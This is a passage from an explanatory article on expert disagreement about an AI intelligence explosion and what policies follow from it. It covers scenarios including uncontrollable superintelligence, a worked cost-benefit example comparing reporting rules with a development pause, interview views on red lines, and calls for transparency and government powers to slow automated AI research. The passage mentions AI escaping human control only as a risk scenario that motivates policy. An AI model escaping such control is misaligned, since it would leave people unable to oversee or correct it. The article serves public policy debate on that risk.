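| Extinction: superintelligence comes soon, and nobody can control it | Slow or stop until someone solves the problem of control | Later cures and slower growth, and new government powers that officials could abuse |
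| Replacement: AI takes over many tasks but leaves the economy and world politics recognisable | Compete as with other technologies, and deal with unemployment, fraud and liability | No safeguards in place when they become necessary |

The first two groups largely agree about how fast AI will improve, but one wants to race and the other wants to stop. Someone who persuades a sceptic that superintelligence will quickly follow AGI could therefore gain an ally or an opponent, depending on what the sceptic believes about control. The categories also overlap. Amadori and colleagues cite writings by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in connection with all three.

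Each side can accuse the other of putting people in danger. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion thinks sceptics help to delay safeguards that take years to build. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang thinks the warnings do harm, for example by discouraging young people from going to college, and that he calls Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of societal collapse unscientific. Hinton has said that such estimates are a "wild guess". But Huang puts the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%, a far more confident claim, and he offers no calculation for it either.

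People who disagree about the probability of an explosion can still agree on some policies. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an explosion without preparation would do 100 units of harm. A reporting rule would itself do 0.2 units of harm but prevent 10 if an explosion happened, so it is worth having if the chance of an explosion is above 2%. A long pause would do 20 units of harm and prevent 50, so it is worth having only if the chance is above 40%. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's estimate of more than 50% would support both measures, while someone who shares Erdil's 10–20% would support the reporting rule and oppose the pause.

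The interviews fit this pattern. Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, but they split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if crossed. A forecasting researcher said that the more precisely people define a red line, the less it has to do with the danger they care about. Others thought governments couldn't verify compliance. One participant worried that a limit would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late.

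The 22 authors want companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast that research is progressing, possibly with independent auditors on site. They also want governments to develop ways to slow automated research and check that everyone complies. They admit that officials could abuse such powers, for instance by holding back every company except a favoured one.

In July, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia made a similar request. They asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, but not necessarily to use them. Shivam reports that Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, explained that researchers don't simply stop working on AI because nobody is willing to stop alone. If one company paused, its rivals would carry on, and it would lose its influence over what they built. This is a reasonable answer to critics who say that laboratory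 staff can't really believe their own warnings, although staff with well-paid jobs also have a financial reason to accept it.

Better reporting would also help explain the original disagreement, because university researchers would see some of the evidence that laboratory staff already have. If the two groups' opinions then moved closer together, unequal access to evidence must have caused much of the divide. If they didn't, selection, incentives or habit would be a more likely explanation.
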